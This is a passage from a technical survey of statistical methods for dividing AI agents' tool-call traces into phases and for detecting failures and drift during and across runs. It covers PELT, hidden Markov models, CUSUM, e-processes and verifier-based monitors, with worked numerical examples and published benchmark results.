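
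*EPISTEME* (2026) illustrates how such a label can cover calls with different purposes. In that system, the agent must declare the purpose of each call when making it. In 400 completed runs by two models, 39% of the 3,714 shell calls were for collecting information, 36% for testing a hypothesis and 21% for verification.

One possible remedy is a kernel cost, which measures how similar the calls in a segment are without requiring identical labels. *When to Switch* (2026) uses this cost with PELT to divide robot demonstrations into subskills. If every call has a similarity of 1 to itself, a segment of n calls has cost n − S/n, where S is the sum of the similarities between all ordered pairs of calls in the segment, including each call paired with itself.

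If calls with the same label have a similarity of 1 and all others have 0, the original twelve-call trace has a cost of 12 − 36/12 = 9. A cut in the middle lowers this to 6. The method's advantage comes from intermediate similarities based on features such as running time, output length and errors. Two quick shell commands that print long files could then count as similar, and a slow test run as different from both. The penalty of 4.97 doesn't apply to this cost, so the analyst needs another way to choose a penalty.

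No published study seems to have tested PELT or kernel methods on agents' tool-call traces against human-labelled phases. The closest applications use other data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, divide robot movements into phases to choose frames for a vision-language model to judge. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies PELT to a series with one value per run, which is closer to detecting drift across runs than to dividing a run into phases. It treats each boundary only as a candidate until another measurement changes at the same point. The same precaution is sensible for tool calls, because the case for using PELT on them still rests on arithmetic and its record in other fields.

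### Hidden Markov models

PELT treats every segment as new, so if an agent reads, edits and then reads again, the result doesn't link the two reading phases. A hidden Markov model is a better choice when phases recur. It assumes that the agent is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities of producing each label (emission probabilities) and of moving to each state at the next step.

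*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes how researchers use hidden Markov models to study people solving problems on a computer. The researcher chooses the number of states in advance and interprets each one mainly from its emission probabilities. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of states for each sequence of actions.

In November 2026, Li and Wang (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, applied this approach to 114,662 tool calls by eight coding agents. The agents had to prove that existing programs met their specifications, using the proof checker Lean. Li and Wang reduced the calls to five labels: reading, writing, building (compiling and checking the proof), querying the Lean language server, and other. They then fitted a model with five states to all the runs together. Each column of the table shows how the calls from one state divide among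 the five types, in percent. ("Query" replaces Li and Wang's technical abbreviation for the language server.)

| Type of call | Read state | Write state | Write+read state | Query state | Query+read state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 94.4 | 11.1 | 22.3 | 3.5 | 14.6 |
| Write | <1 | 84.2 | 51.3 | <1 | 3.2 |
| Build | 1.9 | <1 | 17.3 | <1 | <1 |
| Query | 1.9 | 3.7 | <1 | 94.7 | 81.6 |
| Other | 1.2 | <1 | 8.1 | <1 | <1 |

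A single label dominates each of four states, so these states add fairly little to the labels. The "write+read" state is more informative because it represents a period of drafting in which the agent also reads and builds.

A read can therefore belong to either the drafting or the reading state, depending on the calls around it. Suppose a drafting agent keeps drafting at the next step with probability 0.95, a reading agent keeps reading with probability 0.90, and each otherwise switches to the other state. If one read occurs between two writes, the probability of staying in the drafting state throughout is 0.95 × 0.223 × 0.95, or about 0.20. The probability of switching to the reading state and back is 0.05 × 0.944 × 0.10, or about 0.005. The model therefore treats the read as part of drafting instead of splitting the phase. With these numbers, a separate reading phase becomes more probable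 only when there are at least four reads in a row.

The fitted model can also be used to compare agents. For each agent, the table gives the percentage of its calls in each state and the percentage of the 159 programs it proved correct.

| Agent | Read | Write | Write+read | Query | Query+read | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.4 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 2.8 | 35.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 3.8 |
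| GPT-6 Sol | 23.5 | 0.8 | 72.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.0 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 16.9 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 35.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Li and Wang also fitted separate transition probabilities for each agent. When Opus 5.5 left the reading state, it moved to one of the two writing states 97% of the time, compared with 43% for GLM 5.3, which more often queried the language server and then returned to reading. Li and Wang suggest that Opus 5.5 did well because it gathered information early and quickly turned it into proofs. This is plausible, but Opus 4.5 had a broadly similar cycle of editing and checking and proved only 3.8% of the programs, so the phases are much less useful for explaining which agents succeeded than for describing how they worked.

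The model's estimates of how long phases last also need care because they can exceed the number of calls an agent is allowed. If an agent stays in a state with probability *a* at each step, the expected length of the phase is 1/(1 − *a*) calls. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives over 400 calls of uninterrupted drafting, although its limit was 100 calls per program. The estimate is this high because once the agent started drafting, it rarely stopped before the run ended.

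Li and Wang chose five states because that was the largest number that gave stable results from different random starting points. This shows that the fitting was reliable, but not that people would recognise the same phases. *FileGram* (2026), a study of how agents work with files, rejected hidden Markov models because they would need labelled transition data. Li and Wang's model didn't need any, since the Baum-Welch algorithm estimates the probabilities from unlabelled sequences. Checking whether the states match the phases people recognise still requires labels.

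### Measuring agreement with human phases

B-cubed F1 is useful for comparing a division with one made by a person. It measures whether the right steps are grouped together. For each step, precision is the share of its predicted group that belongs to the phase the person assigned it to, and recall is the share of that phase that is in the predicted group. Both shares include the step itself. The score is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall over all steps.

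Boundary F1 measures whether the cuts are in the right places. It combines precision, the share of predicted cuts that match a human cut, with recall, the share of human cuts that the method found.

Suppose a person divides the twelve-call trace after call 6. The scores for several possible divisions are:

| Predicted cuts | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
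| After call 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After call 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| After calls 3, 6 and 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| After every call | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

If a cut is off by one call, the B-cubed score stays high, but the cut gets no credit under exact boundary matching. Truong and colleagues describe a boundary score that counts a cut as correct if it falls within a chosen margin of a true one. If a division includes every true cut plus some extra ones, B-cubed precision stays at 1 and recall falls.

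### Results on CodeTraceBench

The best available test uses CodeTraceBench, a collection of coding-agent runs that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *CodeTracer*. It covers four agent programs and five language models. The researchers gave each step one of five stage labels: checking the environment, installing dependencies, inspecting and debugging, patching, or verifying. They had the task's reference solution and could run the code to settle unclear cases.

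The researchers labelled 15% of the runs twice to check how consistent their labels were. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) for the step that caused a failure. This figure doesn't cover the stages, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on how closely a method could be expected to match the stage boundaries.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentPProf on 405 of these runs, which contain 2,948 human-marked stages. They used exact boundaries with no margin.

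| Method | B-cubed F1 | Boundary F1 | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model segmentation | 0.764 | 0.480 | 0.793 | 0.736 |
| Statistical recurrence | 0.663 | 0.266 | 0.782 | 0.575 |
| Small language model, turn by turn | 0.650 | 0.257 | 0.557 | 0.792 |
| Grouping by raw action | 0.541 | – | 0.891 | 0.388 |

All the methods received the same inputs but differed greatly in how they could use them. The language-model segmenter, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, read the prompts, commands and output summaries and marked each place where the agent switched to a different piece of work. It could reread and revise its marks, but it did not see the human labels.

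AgentPProf's statistical segmenter scores each transition by how much more often the two operations occur together than chance would predict, then sets the threshold for a cut automatically. It doesn't use a language model and, like PELT, doesn't take into account what the operations mean. In the twelve-call trace, the transition from read to edit scores 0.08, where 1 means the two always occur together. All other transitions score at least 0.76, so the method would cut in the right place.

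The language model clearly did better on both scores, but none of these results applies to a names-only trace, because every method had access to the commands and outputs. Grouping by raw action is the nearest equivalent, and its F1 was only 0.541. The language model also required more resources, using an average of about 30,000 input tokens per run and taking 37 minutes to process all 405 runs, with up to four in progress at once.

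Codex made 4,496 marks for the 2,948 human stages, or about 11 per run compared with 7. It both divided stages too finely and missed some human boundaries, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that its errors came from the fine division and not from missing transitions. If Codex had only subdivided the human stages, it would have found every human boundary, and its B-cubed precision would have been 1, not 0.793. Assuming that the boundary score pools all the runs and that the first mark in each run only opens it, the published counts imply that about 39% of Codex's other marks were at a human boundary and that it found about 63% of the human boundaries. Some of the misses may be off by only a step or two, but an exact score treats them the same as larger errors.

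### The scale of a phase

The ranking reversed when Zheng and colleagues applied the same methods to OSWorld-Human, a set of 287 desktop sessions. Statistical recurrence reached a B-cubed F1 of 0.786, while the language model, with unchanged instructions, fell to 0.448. A simple classifier trained on human-marked examples scored highest, at 0.816.

According to Zheng and colleagues, Codex divided these sessions into whole tasks, while humans divided them into smaller groups. Codex therefore cut too finely on one dataset and too coarsely on the other. The instruction asked for a mark wherever the agent's "responsibility" changed, but this could mean moving from opening a menu to typing in a box, or from editing a spreadsheet to sending an email. Even a very capable model cannot determine from this instruction which of these the analyst means. The trained classifier had an advantage because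 its examples showed the intended scale.

Other projects state explicitly how finely to divide a run. *FileGram* also uses a language model to divide runs, but limits each run to five episodes and merges episodes with fewer than three events. *HISR* (2026) uses a segmentation prompt that specifies stages with distinct subgoals and includes a numerical guide for judging whether a division is too coarse. Such limits make the results more consistent, though they may not fit every run. An average run in the CodeTraceBench test has seven stages, so a five-episode limit would be too low for it.

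Setting a limit of this kind, like setting the penalty in PELT or the number of states in a hidden Markov model, means deciding how large a phase should be. Before comparing methods, it makes sense to mark the phases in a few dozen runs by hand at the desired scale and choose the setting whose phases best match them.

### Boundaries that the agent declares

The agent can also mark its own phases, as in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, where each newly declared hypothesis about the bug starts a phase. The agents made 4,464 declarations in 876 runs. These averaged 52 tokens each and added 9.8% to the text the agents wrote. The median phase lasted 9.5 tool calls, but a tenth of the phases lasted 37 or more, so cutting at fixed intervals would not reproduce them.

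To test whether actions alone could identify a declared phase, the study removed the hypotheses, gave a language model the actions from each phase, and asked it to match them to the right hypothesis from the same run. The model was correct 49.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% by chance. When the same runs were cut into segments of equal length, it was correct 43.1% of the time. The declared boundaries gave better results than equal cuts, by more than chance can explain, but most of the apparent coherence comes from neighbouring actions, which tend to be related.

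In another experiment, the study's first author tried to find 40 declared boundaries in 13 runs by looking only at the commands and outputs. He or she placed 62 marks and came within one step of 24 boundaries (60% recall, 39% precision), while random marks would have matched 11.5 on average. The first author knew how phases were defined but didn't know the code, so an expert might do better. A mechanical rule that cut the run after every test did no better than chance.

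Declarations may not mark exactly when an agent changes direction. In the matching test, moving each boundary two messages earlier raised accuracy from 22% to 27% in one sample, perhaps because agents begin to pursue a new idea before they announce it. The study did not test whether this difference was statistically reliable. Some boundaries were also prompted by a reviewer model that could see the correct fix. If a run failed twice, this model rejected the current hypothesis and suggested a new direction, so the runs probably contain more abrupt changes than ordinary work.

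*EPISTEME*'s declarations describe the purpose of single calls, so they can distinguish a shell command that tests an idea from one that verifies a fix. In 197 runs by a Qwen model, 73% of the calls that changed something were immediately followed by a verification or a test of a hypothesis. An analyst could use the declared types as labels for PELT or a hidden Markov model, which would avoid the problem of the shared tool name. However, the agent chooses the types itself and may choose the wrong one if it misunderstands what it is doing. Both kinds of declaration must also be in the agent's instructions before the run starts, so neither can help with existing logs.

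## Detecting a change while a run is in progress

A monitor that raises alarms during a run needs several calls after a change to distinguish it from random variation. Many agent runs last only a few dozen calls, so a run may end before the monitor has enough evidence.

### The CUSUM rule

Suppose an agent's tool calls normally fail 10% of the time, and its operator wants an alarm if the failure rate jumps to 40%. Each call gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable its outcome is after and before such a change:

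score = ln (probability after the change / probability before the change)

A failed call scores ln (0.4/0.1) = 1.386, and a successful one scores ln (0.6/0.9) = −0.405.

If the change came at call *k*, the calls before it are equally probable with or without the change. The evidence for the change is therefore the sum of the scores from call *k* onwards. The operator doesn't know *k*, so the cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum. This is easy to update. A total below zero can only hold back later evidence, so the rule replaces it with zero:

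Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score of call *t*)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold *h*. With *h* = ln 100, or about 4.6, four failures in five calls are enough:

| Call | Outcome | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error | 1.386 | 1.39 |
| 2 | Success | −0.405 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Error | 1.386 | 2.37 |
| 4 | Error | 1.386 | 3.75 |
| 5 | Error | 1.386 | 5.14 (alarm) |

The floor at zero matters more in longer runs. Without it, 20 successful calls would bring the total down to −8.1, and it would then take six failures in a row just to bring the total back above zero.

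### False alarms and detection delay

After the change, the average score per call is 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311, so the total takes about 15 calls (4.6/0.311) to reach the threshold. Before the change, the average score is −0.226, so the total stays near zero most of the time.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard guarantee for false alarms. If nothing changes, a threshold of h keeps the average time to an alarm to at least eʰ observations. A threshold of ln 100 therefore guarantees an average of at least 100 calls before a false alarm. Raising it to ln 1,000 increases that minimum to 1,000 calls but adds only about seven calls to the detection delay.

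According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden was the first to set a minimum for the average time to a false alarm and then look for the rule with the smallest worst-case delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by this standard, as *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) notes. A cleverer rule that uses the same scores therefore can't do much better. The delay depends mainly on the size of the change:

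| Change | Average score after the change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate rises from 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 104 calls |
| A tool's share of calls rises from 30% to 60% | 0.192 | 24 calls |
| Failure rate rises from 10% to 40% | 0.311 | 15 calls |
| A tool's share of calls rises from 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 3 calls |
| Failure rate rises from 10% to 90% | 1.76 | 3 calls |

These formulas are approximations for long sequences. In the fourth row, each use of the tool scores 3.91, which is below the threshold, so the alarm needs at least two uses, which take about four calls on average, not three. For the rise from 10% to 40%, enumerating the possible sequences gives an average delay of about 14 calls and a false alarm about every 860 calls, far less often than the guaranteed limit of one every 100. An operator can therefore use simulation to set a lower threshold than the guarantee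 suggests.

In a run of a few dozen calls, a monitor can catch a large, abrupt change, such as a tool that stops working or one that the agent suddenly starts to use all the time. It can also catch a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 40% if the rise starts early enough. A rise from 10% to 20% is almost impossible to detect within one run, although it may show up as drift across many runs.

Data from real agents show the same limit. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, the CUSUM monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* caught only 4.8% of 771 failed runs when false alarms were limited to 5%. In 61% of the failed runs, at most three steps remained after things went wrong, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught 51% of the 53 runs with at least nine steps left.

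### Bayesian online detection

CUSUM gives one number and an alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced a method of the same name that instead gives a probability for every possible time since the last change. This time is usually called the "run length", but it is unrelated to the length of an agent's run.

At each new call, the current segment either continues, which makes the run length one longer, or ends, which starts a new segment. The analyst chooses the probability of a new segment, called the hazard. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of the new call given the earlier calls in that segment. It then multiplies by the hazard if a new segment starts, or by one minus the hazard if the segment continues, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

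Suppose eight successful calls come before three failures. The hazard is 5%, and every failure rate is equally probable at the start of a segment. The probabilities develop as follows:

| After call | No change so far | Last change at the first failure | Last change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (success) | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| 9 (failure) | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 10 (failure) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
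| 11 (failure) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

After the second failure, the most probable run length drops to two calls. The operator didn't have to specify the new failure rate, and the output shows how uncertain the change's position still is. But the result depends on the hazard, which is a guess unless earlier runs provide an estimate. The probabilities also don't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

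Storage grows with every call, so *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) studies ways to limit it, such as dropping very unlikely run lengths. With only a few dozen calls, an operator can keep all the run lengths.

### Evidence that can be checked after every call

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate keeps that rate only if the operator runs it once. An operator who repeats the test after every call and stops the agent at the first significant result will stop much more than 5% of healthy runs.

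E-processes avoid this problem. An e-process is a non-negative quantity whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever the analyst decides to stop. It resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on a change at odds that are fair or worse if there is none. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses Ville's inequality, under which the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α if nothing changes. If the alarm is set at 20, a run with no change therefore has at most a 5% chance of triggering it, no matter how often the operator looks.

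The simplest e-process is the likelihood ratio. In the tool-failure example, each error multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success multiplies it by 2/3. The five calls in the CUSUM table give 4, 2.7, 10.7, 42.7 and 170.7, so the ratio passes 20 at the fourth call and 100 at the fifth.

This version tests whether the failure rate has been 40% from the start, and a long healthy stretch will drive its value close to zero. To detect later changes, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every call and combine them, either by adding them up or with a rule like CUSUM's. The result, called an e-detector, guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms.

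An operator can also keep the stronger guarantee for a single run. If the run can't exceed 50 calls, the operator can start a new e-process at each call and average all 50. The average is still an e-process, so a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the e-process that starts when the change happens makes up only one-fiftieth of the average, so it has to reach about 1,000 to trigger the alarm on its own. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 40%, this takes about 22 calls instead of 15.

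### When calls depend on each other

The calculations so far assume that outcomes are independent before and after the change. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) lists the same assumption for the Bayesian method. Tool calls often violate this assumption, for example because agents retry calls that have just failed.

Suppose 10% of calls fail in normal operation, but a call that follows a failure fails half the time. Streaks of four failures, which are enough for a CUSUM alarm, then begin about once every 160 calls, compared with about once every 11,000 calls if failures were independent. The operator would get many alarms about ordinary retries.

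The remedy is to calculate each score conditional on the previous call. If a second failure in a row has a probability of 50% in normal operation and 80% after the change, it scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 instead of 1.386. Xu and colleagues argue that CUSUM can still find a large shift when observations are moderately dependent. That makes missing such a shift less of a concern, but it doesn't preserve the guarantee about false alarms.

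### When the task itself changes phase

A coding agent may run tests in 1% of its calls while it looks for a bug and in 50% while it repairs one. A detector built for that change will raise an alarm in every normal run, roughly four calls into the repair phase.

Scoring each call given the current phase is better. A hidden Markov model can estimate the phase from the calls so far, and the monitor can then compare the agent's testing during repair with the usual amount of testing during repair. However, a flexible phase model can classify a problem as normal behavior. For example, an agent stuck in a loop of failing tests looks like an agent in a long repair phase. The monitor should therefore also score how long each phase lasts.

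*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) applies fixed rules to a run's Graphectory graph and its sequence of phases. It uses rules rather than a language-model judge because the judge's answers vary, which would add to the instability of an agent whose behavior already varies from run to run.

Sometimes the operator wants to detect a normal change of phase. Xu and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about its final answer at each reasoning step and found that it usually dropped suddenly. The drop came about a third of the way through on easy problems and just over halfway through on hard ones. Stopping when CUSUM detected the drop saved 11.1% of the tokens, with an average accuracy of 63.1%. Two other early-stopping methods had average accuracies of 59.8% and 58.7%.

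### When the later distribution is unknown

CUSUM needs a specific alternative, and the wrong one can make it useless. If the operator prepares for a failure rate of 40% but the rate rises only to 20%, the average score after the change is 0.2 × 1.386 − 0.8 × 0.405 = −0.047, so the total tends to fall and any alarm happens by chance. Underestimating the increase does less harm. If the rate rises to 90%, the same detector needs about four calls to raise an alarm, compared with three for a detector designed for 90%.

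One remedy is to run several detectors for different alternatives and average their evidence. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that such a mixture of e-detectors keeps the false-alarm guarantee. With equal weights on failure rates of 20%, 40% and 80%, the detector for the true rate needs at most three times as much evidence as it would alone. This raises the log threshold by at most ln 3, or about 1.1, and delays detection of a rise to 40% by about 3.5 calls.

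*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) cites a method for sequences of labels that uses universal coding, a data compression technique, to learn the distribution after the change as data arrive. This seems less promising for a short trace with many different labels, because the run may end before the method has learned the new distribution.

Detection also depends on an accurate estimate of the distribution before the change. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor calibrated on one language model's runs raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs, although the tasks and tools were the same. Recalibrating the monitor on the second model's own runs raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.89.

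### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) applies sequential testing to scores from a verifier, a model that estimates after each step whether the agent is likely to succeed. The method assumes that the run will succeed until the scores give enough evidence against it. This differs from change-point detection because a run may be heading for failure from the first step.

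The method has three steps:

1. Collect runs with verifier scores and known outcomes.
2. For each step number, train a simple classifier on the scores so far. Its output gives an estimate of how much more probable these scores are in a failed run than in a successful one.
3. Find the highest value that this ratio reaches in each successful run, and set the threshold so that few of these maximum values exceed it.

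The third step is necessary because the ratio is only an estimate, so Ville's threshold of 1/α no longer comes with a guarantee. With the study's settings and a false-alarm limit of 5%, setting the threshold alone requires at least 116 successful runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematical problems and questions, with two tool-calling agents and one reasoning model. For the tool-calling agents, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the run after each call. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

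| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier score | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator caught the most failures among the methods that stayed within the limit. But a limit of 40% is too high for most purposes, and the token savings can be small. On the MATH dataset, early stopping used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have used about the same number of tokens and kept about 84% of the correct answers.

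Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, question whether E-valuator's added complexity is necessary. In their tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score was competitive with E-valuator and raised alarms earlier. A version of E-valuator that used Ville's threshold also exceeded its false-alarm limit in some settings. The speed comparison isn't quite fair, because it averages the delay only over the failures each method caught, so a method that catches additional failures late will look slower.

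The choice of signal made a bigger difference. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using a trained verifier caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors using the model's own token probabilities caught around half. E-valuator's verifiers also read the content of each step, so none of these results shows how well monitoring would work on a names-only trace.

### Betting on observable events

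*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with events such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits. An algorithm learns rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeats an action and the call fails". At each step, an e-process-like bet gains value if any rule applies and loses value otherwise.

The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks, with a small language model, Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 runs to learn the rules and 120 to test them:

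| | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 29 | 69 |
| Successful runs | 3 | 19 |

Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens. Of the runs that continued, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without the monitor. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but this is based on only 22 successful runs, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%. The monitor stopped failed runs at about twice the rate of successful ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

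The method is also slow. With the published settings, a step where a rule applies multiplies the evidence by only 1.065, while any other step multiplies it by 0.768. The alarm goes off only when the evidence reaches 100, which can't happen before step 73 even if a rule applies at every step. This may suit agents that run for hundreds of steps, but a run of a few dozen calls would end before the alarm could go off.

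### Interventions triggered by repeated calls

After the pilot experiment on loop detection, Yang and colleagues built ToolPulse, which looks for five patterns during a run and messages the agent when it finds one, so that the agent can act on it. They tested it on 90 bug-fixing tasks in Python, C++ and Java. Three language models attempted each task once without help and once with each of four kinds of message, for 1,350 runs in total.

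Two of the patterns have exact definitions, so every trigger counts as valid. For the other three, a language model judged whether the trigger was justified. The last column shows how often the agent then corrected the problem instead of pausing it.

| Trigger | Valid triggers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 164 of 164 | 20 of 164 |
| Editing a file that the agent has not viewed | 86 of 86 | 41 of 86 |
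| The same sequence of action types three times in a row | 29 of 48 | 19 of 29 |
| Three consecutive stretches with similar numerical features | 1,134 of 1,841 | 699 of 1,134 |
| The same error twice, with no change to the program or environment between | 110 of 154 | 100 of 110 |

The main experiment's results for repeated errors look impressive, but they probably include some corrections that agents would have made without help. The study doesn't report how often this would have happened. In the pilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated a call exactly three times without intervention, and each time it did something else at the next step.

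The messages hardly affected the number of bugs fixed. The agents fixed 101 of 270 without messages, and 105, 104, 99 and 103 with the four kinds of message. The most successful message was the simplest, a short reminder of what the agent had just done. Advice written by a second language model didn't do better. The similarity detector often went off again at the next step. Yang and colleagues point out that breaking a loop may remove an obstacle, but the agent still has to find and fix the bug.

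*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports a more successful intervention. Software recalculated the total in an agent's answer from its tool results and checked that the agent had made all the required calls. If a check failed, the software returned the run to an earlier step and told the agent which check failed. This fixed 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same step. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%.

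The difference is probably because a wrong total is an error in the answer, while a repeated call is only a sign that something may be wrong. These checks need tool results and a task with a verifiable answer. When a broken tool caused the loop, retrying gave the same broken result, and the alarm helped mainly by ending the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Hallucination onset as a related case

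The most detailed measurements of detection delay come from text, not tool calls. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) treats the first token of a false statement as a change point. The study used 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Of these texts, 943 contained at least one such passage. Each token had 33 numerical features, including the probability the model assigned to it.

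Itkin set every detector to allow an average of 100 correct tokens between false alarms:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Theoretical minimum | 1.3 tokens | – |

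The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the text raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm budget is also looser than it sounds. A text has about 120 tokens, so a typical correct text would set off about one false alarm. Likewise, a guarantee of 100 calls between false alarms is weak protection for an agent run of 50 calls.

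About two-thirds of the improvement from the linear classifier to the recurrent network came from scoring each token better. Adding up the scores with CUSUM accounted for less than a quarter. An operator who wants faster alarms should probably try a more informative score before a more elaborate rule for adding up the scores.

Theory predicted the remaining delay poorly. The standard formula, which assumes independent scores, gave 5.9 tokens for the recurrent network, half the delay Itkin observed. But neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the usual long-sequence correction for this gave 126 tokens, more than ten times the observed delay. The correction assumes that detection takes much longer than the scores stay correlated, which was not the case. An alarm in a short agent run may well also come while the calls are still correlated, so its delay has to be measured on real runs.

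## Detecting drift across runs

An analyst finds drift by comparing whole runs from different periods, because a change too small to detect within one run can be obvious across a few hundred.

### Four kinds of drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Agents can show all four:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
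| Sudden | A new process replaces the old one at once | A provider updates the model, or a search tool breaks, for every run |
| Gradual | The old and new processes coexist while the new one takes over | A team gives a revised prompt to 10% of runs, then half, then all |
| Incremental | Many small changes add up | Developers add a sentence to the prompt every week |
| Recurring | An earlier process returns | The mix of tasks shifts towards invoices at the end of each month |

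Changes can overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction to write less. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and the company's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

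### Comparing two windows

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference window, a period when the agent worked acceptably and nothing important is known to have changed. Leave out runs that were in progress during an update, because they combine two versions.
2. Compute a measure in the reference window and in a recent window. It might be the share of runs that contain a particular activity or transition.
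3. Test whether the difference could be due to chance.
4. If chance is an unlikely explanation, find where the change began.
5. Look for a cause in the records of the model, prompt, tools and tasks.

In the example log, one run in ten submits its work without testing. Suppose that four of the next ten runs do so. Fisher's exact test takes the five untested runs among the twenty as given and calculates how often a random split would be at least this uneven. There are 15,504 ways to choose which five runs are untested, and 2,352 of them (15%) put at most one in the first window. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.30, so the test doesn't separate this change from chance. With larger windows, the same shares give much stronger evidence:

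| Runs in each window | Untested runs, before and after | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 4 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 2 and 8 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 3 and 12 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 10 and 40 | 0.000001 |

If the true rates are 10% and 40%, an analyst needs roughly 40 runs in each window for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, because the observed shares will vary around those rates.

The test should treat each run, rather than each call, as one observation, because calls in the same run come from the same task and are not independent. For a measure such as reads per edit, the analyst can shuffle whole runs between the two windows thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

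A single comparison can also cover the whole process. *Process Variant Analysis Across Continuous Features* (2024) slides two neighbouring windows along a log and computes the earth mover's distance between them. This distance is the least total change needed to turn one window's mix of traces into the other's. Suppose 30% of runs change from S-R-E-T-U to S-R-E-U, and removing one of five steps counts as a change of 0.2. The distance is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The position where the distance peaks is a natural estimate of when the process changed.

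Broad measures like this one can detect many kinds of change but are less sensitive to any particular one. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff for monitors of text and images. Its monitor uses the data so far to learn which difference to bet on, in the manner of an e-process. It detected changes faster than fixed measures on three datasets. A reference set of only 30 items was enough to control false alarms, though 30 runs may still be too few to estimate how often a rare shortcut occurs.

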